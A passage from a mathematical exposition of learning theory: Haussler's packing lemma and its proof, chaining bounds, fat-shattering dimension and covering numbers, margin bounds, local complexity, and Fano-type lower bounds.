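The last expression depends on the fraction $\alpha$ of places in which the vectors differ, but not on $n$. For thresholds on 10,000 points with $k=100$, the theorem gives an upper bound of 2,842 vectors, while the true maximum is 101. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, which does not use the separation, gives a bound of 10,001. At $k=1$, the theorem bounds the size of all of $V$, and its bound matches the Sauer–Shelah bound up to a factor that depends on $d$.

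The bound has the same form as the packing bound $(3R/r)^d$ for a ball of radius $R$ in $d$-dimensional space, with $\alpha$ in place of $r/R$. The vectors lie in an $n$-dimensional cube, which can contain exponentially many well-separated points in $n$, but the packing numbers of a set of VC dimension $d$ grow no faster than those of a $d$-dimensional region as $\alpha$ shrinks. In terms of the sample distance $\rho_S$, the exponent doubles to $2d$, because $\rho_S$ is the square root of the fraction of disagreements.

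### The older bound and its logarithm

Moran and Yehudayoff (2017), in *On weak ε-nets and the Radon number*, give a short proof of a weaker bound using random sampling and the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Take $M$ vectors that differ pairwise in at least a fraction $\alpha$ of their coordinates, and draw $m$ coordinates at random. A given pair agrees on all of them with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^m\le e^{-\alpha m}$. There are fewer than $M^2/2$ pairs, so with $m=2\ln M/\alpha$ the probability that some pair agrees on all $m$ coordinates is below one half. Some choice of $m$ coordinates therefore distinguishes all $M$ vectors, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives $M\le(em/d)^d$.

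Since $m$ contains $\ln M$, we still have to solve for $M$. Put $x=\ln M/d$. Ignoring the rounding of $m$, the inequality becomes $e^x\le 2ex/\alpha$. Because $\ln x\le x/2$, it follows that $x\le2\ln(2e/\alpha)$, and hence

$$M\le\left(\frac{4e}{\alpha}\ln\frac{2e}{\alpha}\right)^d .$$

Before Haussler, the best bound had this form, and it came from a method that Dudley published in 1978.

The logarithm appears because the sample must be large enough to separate every pair of vectors. Haussler's proof uses only about $2(d+1)/\alpha$ coordinates, so some vectors may coincide on the sample, but the average number of distinct patterns is still at least $|V|/(d+1)$. Ezra (2018), in *Shallow Packings in Geometry*, identifies this inequality as the main conclusion of Haussler's analysis, although Haussler's paper doesn't state it explicitly.

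### Haussler's proof

Haussler's proof joins two vectors by an edge if they differ in exactly one coordinate. It first shows that a set of VC dimension $d$ has at most $d$ times as many edges as vectors. If every two vectors in a set differ in at least two coordinates, the set has no edges, but its restriction to a small sample of coordinates may have many. Haussler applies the bound to this restriction.

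The proof of the edge bound uses an operation called shifting. Choose a coordinate $i$. In every vector with a 1 there, change it to 0, unless the resulting vector already belongs to the set. This has three effects:

1. The number of vectors stays the same.
2. The number of edges does not fall. If both ends of an edge change, the edge moves with them. Suppose that $v$ changes and its neighbour $u$, which also has a 1 in place $i$, does not. Then the set already contained the copy of $u$ with a 0 in that place, and this copy is a neighbour of the changed $v$.
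3. The new set shatters nothing that the old one did not. A vector keeps its 1 in place $i$ only if its copy with a 0 there is also in the set, so the old set contained both.

We repeat this over all coordinates until nothing changes. The process stops because each change removes a 1. In the final set, turning any 1 into a 0 gives another member, so the set shatters the positions of the ones in each of its vectors. Therefore no vector has more than $d$ ones. (Counting such vectors proves the Sauer–Shelah lemma again.) Each edge joins a vector to one with one fewer 1. If we assign each edge to the endpoint with more ones, each vector gets at most $d$ edges. The final set therefore has at most $d$ times as many edges as vectors, and by the first two effects the original set does too.

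The second step turns this count into a statement about probability. Restrict $V$ to $m$ coordinates, draw a vector from the result with any probabilities $P$, and let $B_1,\dots,B_m$ be its entries. If all entries but one are known, the last is uncertain only when both possible completions belong to the set, which makes them the two ends $u,v$ of an edge. A 0/1 variable that equals 1 with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so this edge adds

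$$\frac{P(u)P(v)}{P(u)+P(v)}\le\min(P(u),P(v))$$

to the expected conditional variance. Now give every edge a direction such that at most $d$ edges leave any vector. This is possible because the edge bound holds for every subset of the vectors as well. Charging each edge to the vector it leaves, we get

$$\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(B_i\mid\text{all the other entries})\le\sum_v d\,P(v)=d .$$

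The probabilities have to be arbitrary here because a uniform distribution on $V$ usually becomes uneven after restriction to fewer coordinates.

Separation forces the variance up. Draw a vector uniformly from $V$, choose $m$ different coordinates at random, and reveal its entries at the first $m-1$. Sort the vectors of $V$ into groups that agree on those entries, and let $G$ be the number of groups. Two independent draws from a group of size $g$ are different vectors with probability $1-1/g$. If they are different, they differ in at least $k$ of the remaining $n-m+1$ places, and so differ at the last chosen coordinate with probability at least $k/(n-m+1)$. The variance of a 0/1 variable is half the probability that two independent copies differ. Averaging over the groups, each weighted by its share $g/|V|$ of the vectors, gives

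$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(B_m\mid B_1,\dots,B_{m-1})\ge\frac{k}{2(n-m+1)}\left(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,G}{|V|}\right).$$

By symmetry all $m$ coordinates have the same expected variance given the others, so $m$ times the right-hand side is at most $d$. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits $G$ to $(e(m-1)/d)^d$. Rearranging,

$$|V|\le\frac{(e(m-1)/d)^d}{1-\dfrac{2d(n-m+1)}{km}},$$

provided that the denominator is positive.

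It remains to choose $m$. The sample must be small enough to limit the number of patterns, which raises the numerator, and large enough to keep the denominator above zero. Haussler takes $m=(2d+2)(n+1)/(k+2d+2)$, rounded up. The denominator is then at least $1/(d+1)$ and the numerator at most $e\,(2e(n+1)/(k+2d+2))^d$, which proves the theorem for $k\ge3$. For $k=1$ and $k=2$, the theorem follows directly from the Sauer–Shelah lemma. With $d=10$, $\alpha=0.01$ and large $n$, the sample has about 2,200 coordinates, whereas the older proof needs about 13,000 for a set as large as the theorem allows.

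### A matching lower bound

Haussler also showed that the exponent $d$ is tight. Let $n=sd$, and consider the $s+1$ threshold vectors of length $s$, from $00\ldots0$ and $10\ldots0$ up to $11\ldots1$. Let $V$ be the set of all concatenations of $d$ threshold vectors. It has $(s+1)^d>(n/d)^d$ members, and its VC dimension is $d$ because it shatters a set of coordinates exactly when no two of them lie in the same block of length $s$.

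Few members of $V$ are close to any given one. To specify a vector that differs from $v$ in $j$ places, it is enough to say how the $j$ differences are divided among the blocks and whether each block's threshold moves left or right. This leaves at most

$$2^d\binom{k+d}{d}<\left(\frac{2e(k+d)}{d}\right)^d$$

vectors within $k$ places of $v$. Now pick any vector, discard all those within $k$ places of it, pick another from the rest, and continue. The process runs for at least $\big(n/(2e(k+d))\big)^d$ steps, and the vectors it picks differ pairwise in more than $k$ places.

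The upper bound has $2e$ where this one has $1/(2e)$, a ratio of about 30 for each dimension. Haussler left the best constant open.

### Packing and prediction

The variance bound also implies that after a learner sees $m-1$ labels at random points, the expected variance of the next label is at most $d/m$, so when $m$ is much larger than $d$ the next label is usually easy to predict. If the correct classifier is drawn from a known prior distribution on the class, the best guess errs with probability at most $d/m$, whatever the prior, because the error on an edge is $\min(P(u),P(v))$.

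The directed edges give a prediction strategy that needs no prior. If two vectors fit the known labels but disagree about the missing one, an edge joins them, and the strategy predicts the label in the vector the edge points to. It is wrong only when the edge points away from the correct vector, which happens for at most $d$ of the $m$ coordinates. The chance of error is therefore at most $d/m$, whichever classifier in the class is correct. With $d=10$ and 999 labelled examples, $m=1000$ and the bound is 1%.

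Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy (2017), in *When are epsilon-nets small?*, turn this around and deduce the packing bound from the learning guarantee. They quote Matoušek's remark that Haussler's original argument "looks like a magician's trick". Theirs is much easier to see through. Take a class $F$ of classifiers that disagree pairwise with probability at least $\alpha$. By Markov's inequality, $2d/(\alpha\delta)$ examples are enough for the edge strategy to return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier within $\alpha/2$ of the correct one. If two members of $F$ give the same labels on the sample, the strategy returns the same answer for both, and this answer can't be within $\alpha/2$ of each. On any sample $A$ it therefore succeeds for at most as many members of $F$ as there are distinct patterns $F|_A$. Since it succeeds on average for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the members,

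$$|F|\le\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|F|_A|}{1-\delta}.$$

The learner in the proof may fail with probability up to $\delta$. Setting $\delta=d/(d+1)$, which is $10/11$ for $d=10$, and applying the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives exactly $e(d+1)(2e/\alpha)^d$.

This argument works with any deterministic learner that has a guarantee. If the learner returns just any classifier that fits the data, the standard guarantee requires a sample of order $(d/\alpha)\log(1/\alpha)$, and the argument gives the older packing bound. The extra logarithm in that bound comes from the sample size.

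### The rate $\sqrt{d/n}$

In the sample distance, Haussler's theorem gives

$$N(r)\le e(d+1)\left(\frac{2e}{r^2}\right)^d .$$

This applies to the loss vectors too, since comparing predictions with the correct labels flips the same coordinates in every vector and leaves all distances unchanged. Subtracting 1/2 from every entry changes neither the distances nor the Rademacher complexity, and it gives every vector length 1/2. The chaining bound with constant 12, doubled by symmetrization, then becomes

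$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{h\in H}\big(L_D(h)-L_S(h)\big)\le\frac{24}{\sqrt n}\int_0^{1/4}\sqrt{\ln(e(d+1))+d\ln\frac{2e}{r^2}}\;dr\le18\sqrt{\frac dn} .$$

The integral is finite because $\sqrt{\ln(1/r)}$ grows very slowly as $r$ goes to zero.

No proof can improve the order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Suppose that the class shatters $d$ points, that the inputs are uniform on them and that the correct label is always 0. Some hypothesis assigns 1 to exactly the points that the sample under-represents, and its expected gap is about $0.4\sqrt{d/n}$ when $d$ is large and $n$ is much larger than $d$.

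For $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, the rate $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.03, while $\sqrt{d\ln(n/d)/n}$ is about 0.08. Including the constants reverses the comparison. The integral above bounds the expected gap by 0.49, whereas the earlier bound from counting labelings is 0.13. The largest gap in the shattered example is about 0.012. For this $d$, the chained bound becomes smaller than the counting bound only when $n$ passes roughly $10^{53}$. Chaining therefore gives the correct scaling of the gap with $d$ and $n$, but counting labelings gives a smaller bound for any real sample.

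Chaining removes the logarithm, and it would do so even with the older packing bound. That bound adds a term of order $d\ln\ln(1/r)$ to the metric entropy, but the term's square root is also integrable, and the 0.49 rises to a little under 0.6. Applying Haussler's theorem at a single radius leaves the logarithm in place, as it did for thresholds. Chaining with the Sauer–Shelah lemma alone doesn't remove it either, because the lemma gives the same count $(en/d)^d$ at every radius. Chaining needs a covering number that depends on the radius and not on $n$, and both packing bounds supply one.

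### What the sharper bound buys

With $d=10$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the older bound allows about $e^{88}$ vectors and Haussler's about $e^{66}$. The first is about three billion times the second, but chaining uses only the square roots of their logarithms, which are 9.4 and 8.1. Haussler's theorem matters more when a result depends on the count itself, or on its logarithm at a single scale. Ezra lists several uses of packing bounds, including Matoušek's asymptotically tight bounds in geometric discrepancy, the study of how evenly a set of points can be split in two.

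The theory of nets has an example that bears on learning. An $\varepsilon$-net for a family of sets is a collection of points that meets every set of probability at least $\varepsilon$. If the sample is a net for the regions in which each classifier disagrees with the correct one, then every classifier that fits the sample has error below $\varepsilon$. Finite VC dimension guarantees nets of size of order $(d/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy prove that there are nets of order

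$$\frac1\varepsilon\big(d+\log(\varepsilon K)\big),$$

where $K\ge e/\varepsilon$ bounds the number of sets of probability at most $2\varepsilon'$ that can be pairwise at least $\varepsilon'$ apart, for any $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$. For classes of VC dimension 1, Haussler's theorem gives $K$ of order $1/\varepsilon$, and the net has order $1/\varepsilon$ with no logarithm. With the older packing bound, a factor of order $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ would remain. The points of such a net may need careful selection, so this doesn't mean that a random sample of the same size would do.

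### Small sets and one-sided covers

The quantity $K$ involves only small sets. In learning these are the classifiers close to the correct one, and there may be far fewer of them than Haussler's theorem allows. Ezra calls a family shallow if each of its sets contains at most $w$ of the $n$ points. She assumes that, on any $m$ points, the family produces at most a constant times $m^{d_1}w^{d-d_1}$ patterns with $w$ or fewer ones, for every $w$ up to $m$ and some $d_1$ between 1 and $d$. The number of sets that differ pairwise in more than $k$ places is then of order

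$$\frac{n^{d_1}w^{d-d_1}}{k^d}=\left(\frac nk\right)^d\left(\frac wn\right)^{d-d_1}.$$

Half-planes satisfy the assumption with $d=2$ and $d_1=1$. If each half-plane contains at most 1% of the points, this bound is a hundred times smaller than the general one. Ezra's earlier version, which refined Dudley's method, had an extra factor of $\log^d(n/k)$. She removed it by adapting Haussler's argument and applying it repeatedly, using the bound from each round to justify a smaller sample in the next. Some assumption on the patterns is necessary, because Ezra uses points and axis-parallel rectangles to construct a shallow family whose packing number is still of order $(n/k)^2$.

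Another refinement uses covers that err on only one side, as in the grid argument for thresholds. In *Convex Set Disjointness, Distributed Learning of Halfspaces, and LP Feasibility*, Braverman, Kol and colleagues (2019) prove that for any finite set of points in $d$ dimensions, there are $(d/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ subsets such that the points in any half-space are contained in one of them, and at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all the points are in that subset but outside the half-space. The complement of a half-space is a half-space, so this also gives approximations from inside. The result does not extend to all classes of finite VC dimension.

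### Packing on product spaces

Finite VC dimension is also necessary for a bound on cover size that holds for every distribution. If a class shatters $s$ points and the distribution is uniform on them, then a cover at radius $1/10$, for example, must contain a centre within a tenth of the points of each of the $2^s$ labelings. Each centre is this close to only an exponentially small fraction of the labelings, so the size of the cover grows exponentially with $s$.

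Convex sets in the plane have infinite VC dimension, because they shatter any number of points on a circle. *A packing lemma for VCN_k-dimension and learning high-dimensional data* (Coregliano and Malliaris, 2025) shows that a fixed number of them is still enough to approximate every convex set to any given accuracy when the two coordinates of each point are drawn independently from the same distribution on the line. The number depends on the accuracy but not on the distribution. The relevant quantity is the $\mathrm{VCN}_k$ dimension of a class of functions of $k$ variables, which is the largest VC dimension obtained by fixing all the variables but one. With more than two labels, a generalization of VC dimension is used instead. Fixing one coordinate of a convex set in the plane leaves an interval, so the $\mathrm{VCN}_k$ dimension of this class is finite.

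In the corresponding learning problem, the learner draws $m$ points and sees the labels of all $k$-tuples formed from them, like sampling members of a network and observing every link between them. Coregliano and Malliaris prove that learnability implies a finite cover and that a finite cover implies finite $\mathrm{VCN}_k$ dimension. Together with their earlier work, this makes the three properties equivalent. The first implication uses the same idea as Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy's proof, that one answer can't be close to two well-separated hypotheses. However, the number of label patterns may be far larger here. With yes-or-no labels and $k=2$, the points form $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs, so the general bound on the number of patterns is $2^{m(m-1)}$.

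Priority for this result is disputed. Chernikov and Towsner (2025), in *Higher-arity PAC learning, VC dimension and packing lemma*, write that it is implicit in a proof they published in 2020, though they had not worked out bounds. Their own packing lemma assumes a weaker condition, finite $\mathrm{VC}_k$ dimension, which for $k=2$ limits the size of the square grids that the class can shatter. *Regularity for hypergraphs with bounded VC_2 dimension* (2025) states that Haussler's lemma has no analogue under this condition. The two claims are compatible, as the class of all sets of the form $A\times Y$, with $A$ arbitrary, illustrates. This class can't shatter a two-by-two grid, because membership depends only on the first coordinate, yet there is no limit to how many of its sets can be far apart. Chernikov and Towsner's lemma approximates each set by combining a bounded number of fixed sets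 with lower-dimensional slices that may vary from set to set, and in this example a single slice determines $A$.

### Covers for online prediction

All these covers may depend on the sample or the distribution. In online prediction, points arrive one at a time, and a predictor can use only the points seen so far. Shao and Tao (2026), in *A Sharp Dynamic Haussler Lemma*, ask for a finite family of predictors, fixed in advance, such that for every sequence and every hypothesis in the class, some predictor disagrees with the hypothesis on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the points. Finite VC dimension doesn't guarantee that a small family exists. Thresholds on the line have VC dimension 1, but for any fixed $\alpha$ below 1/4, the number of predictors required grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

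The Littlestone dimension replaces the VC dimension. It is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of points in which the next point may depend on the labels so far and every path of labels agrees with some hypothesis. For a class with Littlestone dimension $d$, Shao and Tao prove that $(C/\alpha)^d$ predictors suffice for sequences of any length, where $C$ is a universal constant, and that some classes need this many up to the value of $C$. Here too, the difficulty was removing a logarithmic factor. Their simplest construction corrects predictions only at randomly sampled points and has an extra factor of $\log^d(1/\alpha)$. Using many small samples reduces this factor to a single logarithm, and letting predictors share their early histories removes it.

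## Real-valued functions: scale-sensitive dimensions, local complexity and lower bounds

The VC dimension isn't defined for regression functions, which output real numbers, and even for classifiers it can be too large to be useful. Half-spaces through the origin in a million dimensions have VC dimension one million, so with 100,000 examples the VC bound is vacuous. But for many learned half-spaces, most training points lie far from the boundary, so a small change in the weights doesn't change their labels. Both cases need a dimension that ignores small differences in output.

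### Shattering at a scale

The pseudo-dimension, due to Pollard, is the size of the largest set $x_1,\dots,x_d$ that has levels $r_1,\dots,r_d$ such that, however we choose a side for each point, some function in the class lies on the chosen side of $r_i$ at every $x_i$. For linear functions with $k$ weights it equals $k$. A finite pseudo-dimension guarantees uniform convergence for bounded functions but is not necessary for it. In *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability*, Alon, Ben-David and colleagues give the example of all functions on the positive integers with values between 0 and $e^{-x}$. With levels $e^{-x}/2$ this class shatters every finite set, so its pseudo-dimension is infinite, although from $x=10$ on its functions are all below 0.00005 and their values barely affect any average.

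Kearns and Schapire's fat-shattering dimension $\mathrm{fat}(\gamma)$ adds a margin $\gamma$, requiring $f(x_i)\ge r_i+\gamma$ or $f(x_i)\le r_i-\gamma$, depending on the chosen side. (Some papers write $\gamma$ for the full distance between the two sides, which is $2\gamma$ here.) In the example above, $\mathrm{fat}(\gamma)$ is $\ln(1/(2\gamma))$ rounded down, which is 3 at $\gamma=0.01$.

For linear functions $x\mapsto w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|\le B$ and $\|x\|\le C$, the same calculation that bounds their Rademacher complexity also bounds this dimension. Suppose the class shatters $m$ points at scale $\gamma$. Then every choice of signs $\sigma$ has a weight vector $w_\sigma$ with $\sigma_i(w_\sigma\cdot x_i-r_i)\ge\gamma$ for all $i$. Adding these inequalities and averaging over random signs removes the levels, because each $\sigma_i$ has mean zero, and leaves

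$$m\gamma\le\mathbb{E}\Big[w_\sigma\cdot\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_ix_i\Big]\le B\,\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_ix_i\Big\|\le BC\sqrt m .$$

Hence $\mathrm{fat}(\gamma)\le(BC/\gamma)^2$. Orthogonal points of length $C$ attain the bound, up to rounding, if the inputs have enough coordinates. With $BC=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the dimension is at most 100, regardless of the number of coordinates.

Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations*, prove a bound of the same order for linear functions with an intercept. They also show that taking the pointwise maximum of $q$ such functions, as one does to describe a polyhedron, multiplies the bound by at most a factor of order $q\log q$. *Tight Sample Complexity of Large-Margin Learning* (2010) gives a bound for data that are long in only a few directions. If removing $j$ directions leaves inputs of length at most $C$,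 and the weight vectors have length at most 1, the dimension is at most $\frac32\big((C/\gamma)^2+j+1\big)$.

The class restricted to $n$ sample points is a set in $n$-dimensional space. If that set is convex, its fat-shattering dimension is the largest $k$ for which its projection onto some $k$ coordinates contains a cube of side $2\gamma$.

### From shattering to covering numbers

Alon and colleagues proved that a class of bounded functions converges uniformly over all distributions exactly when $\mathrm{fat}(\gamma)$ is finite for every $\gamma>0$. The necessity of this condition has a short proof. Suppose the class shatters arbitrarily large sets at scale $\gamma$, and let the inputs be uniform on a shattered set much larger than the sample. Some function in the class lies at least $\gamma$ below the set's levels on the sample and at least $\gamma$ above them elsewhere, and another does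 the opposite. Whatever the levels are, at least one of the two functions has a sample average that differs from its expectation by nearly $2\gamma$ or more.

The other direction goes through covering numbers. Take as distance the largest difference between two functions at any of $n$ points. For functions with values in $[0,1]$, Alon and colleagues showed that

$$\ln N(r)\le\ln2+d\,\log_2\!\Big(\frac{2en}{dr}\Big)\ln\frac{4n}{r^2},\qquad d=\mathrm{fat}(r/4).$$

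This is of order $d\log^2n$, whereas the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives $d\log n$ for classifiers. The second logarithm makes the bound much looser. With 10,000 points, $d=100$ and $r=0.4$, the right-hand side is about 12,900, while the entropy of the whole cube of possible output vectors is only 6,900. They conjectured that $\log n$ was the true order at any fixed radius.

Mendelson and Vershynin, in *Entropy and the Combinatorial Dimension*, got rid of $n$ altogether by measuring distance as a root mean square. For functions with values in $[-1,1]$, every distribution of inputs and $0<r<1$,

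$$N(r)\le\Big(\frac2r\Big)^{K\,\mathrm{fat}(cr)},$$

where $K$ and $c$ are absolute constants. Like Haussler's bound for classifiers, it has the same form as the volume bound for a ball. In the other direction, large shattered sets again force large covers: for some distribution, the covering number is exponential in the dimension.

The result was known for classifiers, where Haussler's theorem is sharper. Real-valued functions are harder because two classifiers that disagree at a point disagree by the full amount, whereas two real-valued functions may be far apart on average and differ only slightly at most points. The proof starts from $M$ functions that are pairwise more than $2r$ apart and has three steps:

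1. *Extract a small sample.* Pick a random set of points of size $\ln M/r^4$, up to a constant. For any one pair, the mean squared difference over these points is close to the mean over all points, except with probability exponentially small in $r^4$ times their number. There are fewer than $M^2$ pairs, so for some choice of points every pair is still more than $r$ apart. Then round all values to multiples of about $r/7$.
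2. *Split the functions.* Two functions drawn at random are usually far apart, so at some point the values are well spread out. At that point, two groups of functions are separated by a distance proportional to $r$, and for some $\beta\le1/2$ the groups contain at least fractions $1-\beta$ and $\beta/2$ of the functions. Discard the rest and split each group again, until only single functions are left. Since $\sqrt{1-\beta}+\sqrt{\beta/2}\ge1$, at least $\sqrt M$ functions survive.
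3. *Count what the class shatters.* Count the pairs that consist of a set of points and a list of levels at which the class shatters it. If both groups in a split shatter the same pair, their union also shatters that pair with the splitting point added, as in the proof of the Sauer–Shelah lemma. The class therefore shatters at least $\sqrt M$ pairs. If it shatters no set of more than $d$ points, the number of possible pairs limits $M$ to $\big(C'\ln M/(dr^5)\big)^{C'd}$ for some constant $C'$.

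Solving for $M$ removes the $\ln M$, as in the older packing bound for classifiers, and gives the theorem. The counting step adapts an idea of Alon and colleagues, who counted over all $n$ points. The extraction step removes $n$ from the bound.

Successive results removed logarithms of $1/r$ from the bound on metric entropy. In 1992 Talagrand bounded the entropy by $\mathrm{fat}(cr)$ times an unspecified power of $\ln(2/r)$, for classes satisfying a mild regularity condition. Mendelson and Vershynin (2002), in *Entropy, Combinatorial Dimensions and Random Averages*, reached the power 2 without that condition, and their later theorem has the power 1. No smaller power works in general, because a ball in a $k$-dimensional space of functions has entropy of order $k\ln(1/r)$ and fat-shattering dimension at most $k$. Rudelson and Vershynin, in *Combinatorics of random processes and sections of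 convex bodies*, removed the last logarithm for classes whose dimension at least halves whenever the scale grows by some fixed factor. They also showed that, for any class, Dudley's integral with the entropy taken for the worst distribution is within a constant factor of $\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\mathrm{fat}(r)}\,dr$.

### How many examples

Chaining can absorb a logarithm in the entropy, as it does for classes of finite VC dimension. Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice (2023), in *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension*, combine it with a bound of Rudelson and Vershynin to remove a factor of $\ln^2(1/\varepsilon)$ from the best earlier sample size. For functions with values in $[0,1]$, all gaps are at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ once

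$$n\ge\frac{K}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\mathrm{fat}(c\varepsilon)+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

For yes-or-no classifiers, this bound matches the lower bound up to constants. For other classes it may be far too large, because it uses the dimension at the finest scale for every step of the chain. For linear functions it requires of order $(BC)^2/\varepsilon^4$ examples, whereas the Rademacher bound shows that $4(BC)^2/\varepsilon^2$ are enough to make the expected gap at most $\varepsilon$. If we let the dimension vary along the chain, the entropy at scale $r$ is of order $(BC/r)^2$. This is the borderline case $p=2$, and the resulting bound is of order $BC\ln n/\sqrt n$, which is still too large by a logarithmic factor.

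A guarantee for a particular learner need not rely on uniform convergence. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) gives a risk bound for real-valued classes that is never worse, up to constants, than a standard bound based on fat-shattering. In *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions*, Bartlett and Long (2023) report a flaw in the proof of a theorem they published in 1998 and give a new proof with a better constant.

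Rudelson and Vershynin came close to settling the conjecture of Alon and colleagues about the largest-difference distance, with $\log^{1+\varepsilon}n$ for any $\varepsilon>0$. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) settles it. Let $\gamma^*$ be the scale above which the fat-shattering dimension is finite. The growth of metric entropy with $n$ depends on the radius as follows.

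| Radius $r$ | Metric entropy on $n$ points |
|---|---|
| below $\gamma^*$ | of order $n$ |
| between $\gamma^*$ and $4\gamma^*$ | at most of order $\log^2n$ |
| above $4\gamma^*$ | at most of order $\log n$ |

A class that converges uniformly has $\gamma^*=0$, so the $\log n$ bound holds at every radius, as conjectured. If $\gamma^*$ is positive, some classes need almost $\log^2n$ at radii below $2\gamma^*$. The proof of the $\log n$ bound represents each function by a fixed number of labelled sample points, from which a fixed rule reconstructs the function to within $r$ on the whole sample. The number of ways to choose the points and round their labels is polynomial in $n$.

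Aiyer and colleagues also show that if the dimension is finite at every scale above $\gamma$, then for any $\varepsilon>0$ all gaps fall below $2\gamma+\varepsilon$ as $n$ grows. This matches the limit set by the shattered-set argument above. Earlier proofs lost a factor of two in passing from packing numbers to covering numbers, whereas the new proof constructs the cover directly. The behaviour between $2\gamma^*$ and $4\gamma^*$ is still open.

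### Margins

The margin of a half-space with unit weight vector $w$ on an example $(x,y)$, with $y=\pm1$, is $y\,(w\cdot x)$. It is positive if the label is right, and its size is the distance from $x$ to the boundary. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, consider inputs of length at most 1 in any number of dimensions. If every training point has margin greater than $\gamma\ge n^{-1/2}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error on new data is at most

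$$c\left(\frac{\ln(e\gamma^2n)}{\gamma^2n}+\frac{\ln(e/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

With a million examples and $\gamma=0.1$, the first fraction is about 0.001, whereas a bound of order $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ gives 0.01. If a fixed fraction of the training points has margins smaller than $\gamma$, the bound adds that fraction and a term of order $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. Grønlund and colleagues had proved a matching lower bound in 2020, so the dependence on the margin, the fraction of points with smaller margins and the sample size is now known up to constants.

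The proof builds a random cover by projecting the weights and inputs onto a random space of dimension about $1/\gamma^2$ times a logarithm and rounding the projected weights to a finite grid. A point with margin $\gamma$ then rarely crosses the boundary. Larsen and Schalburg show that the rounding errors change the training error and the error on new data by similar amounts, so most of them cancel, whereas earlier proofs counted all of them as a loss.

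### Only the neighbourhood of the best hypothesis matters

The rate is faster than $n^{-1/2}$ here because a loss that is almost always zero has a small variance. Local complexity extends this idea to problems where even the best hypothesis makes errors. Let $h^*$ be the best hypothesis in the class, let $\hat h$ be the one with the lowest training loss, and let $X_h=L_D(h)-L_S(h)$ as before. Since $L_S(\hat h)\le L_S(h^*)$, the excess risk satisfies

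$$L_D(\hat h)-L_D(h^*)\le X_{\hat h}-X_{h^*}.$$

The right-hand side is a difference between two gaps, so it tends to be small if $\hat h$ is close to $h^*$. We need a reason for $\hat h$ to be close.

Regression with squared loss provides one. Let $y$ lie in $[0,1]$, and suppose that the class contains $f^*(x)$, the mean of $y$ given $x$. Then the excess risk of $f$ is exactly $\rho_D(f,f^*)^2$, and the losses of $f$ and $f^*$ on any example differ by at most $2|f(x)-f^*(x)|$. Let $\psi(r)$ be the expected largest value of $X_f-X_{f^*}$ over all $f$ within distance $r$ of $f^*$. If the learned function is at distance $r$, then $r^2$ is at most about $\psi(r)$, so $r$ can't be much larger than the solution of the fixed-point equation

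$$r^2=\psi(r),\qquad\psi(r)\approx\frac1{\sqrt n}\int_0^r\sqrt{\ln N(u)}\,du .$$

The integral is Dudley's, taken only up to $r$. Replacing the gaps in $\psi$ by signed sums gives the local Rademacher complexity. A rigorous proof divides the functions into shells across which the distance to $f^*$ doubles, treats each shell separately, and must also relate $\rho_D$ to $\rho_S$. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson developed such a theory in 2005.

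For 1-Lipschitz functions on $[0,1]$ the entropy is of order $1/u$, so ignoring constants $\psi(r)=\sqrt{r/n}$. With a million examples, the global bound, at $r=1$, is 0.001. An excess risk of 0.001 means that the learned function is within $\sqrt{0.001}\approx0.032$ of $f^*$, and at that radius $\psi$ is 0.00018. Repeating the argument gives 0.00012, then 0.00010. The bounds converge to the solution of $\psi(r)=r^2$, which is $r^2=n^{-2/3}$ and decreases faster than the global bound's $n^{-1/2}$.

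If the entropy grows like $u^{-p}$ with $p<2$, the same calculation gives $n^{-2/(2+p)}$, the rate that Rakhlin and colleagues obtained. For a class with $k$ parameters, a ball of radius $r$ needs at most $(3r/u)^k$ smaller balls of radius $u$, so $\psi(r)$ is of order $r\sqrt{k/n}$ and the excess risk is of order $k/n$. With $k=10$ and $n=10{,}000$ this is 0.001, compared with 0.03 for $\sqrt{k/n}$. Classification behaves similarly if the class contains a classifier that is always right, since the excess risk is then the probability of disagreeing with it. In that case, a classifier that fits the sample is guaranteed an error of order $d\ln(n/d)/n$, a standard result that Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy credit to Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

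Offset Rademacher complexity does the localizing in a single formula. Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025), in *A Gapped Scale-Sensitive Dimension and Lower Bounds for Offset Rademacher Complexity*, define it as the expected supremum of

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\sigma_if(x_i)-c\,f(x_i)^2\Big)$$

over differences $f$ between two functions in the class. The squared term penalizes large differences, so no one has to choose a radius.

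With noisy labels, classifiers that are far apart may have almost the same risk, and localization then doesn't help. Suppose the class contains only "always 0" and "always 1", and the label is 1 with probability either $\frac12+\frac1{2\sqrt n}$ or $\frac12-\frac1{2\sqrt n}$. A sample of $n$ labels is not enough to tell these cases apart reliably, and the wrong choice has excess risk $1/\sqrt n$.

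### Lower bounds from packing

That example has two hypotheses. A packing supplies many more, and so a stronger lower bound. Suppose that nature picks one of $M$ candidates at random, and that the relative entropy between the sample distributions of any two is at most $\Delta$. Relative entropy measures how easily data distinguish two distributions, and it adds up over independent examples. Fano's inequality states that any procedure for guessing the candidate from the sample errs with probability at least

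$$1-\frac{\Delta+\ln2}{\ln M}.$$

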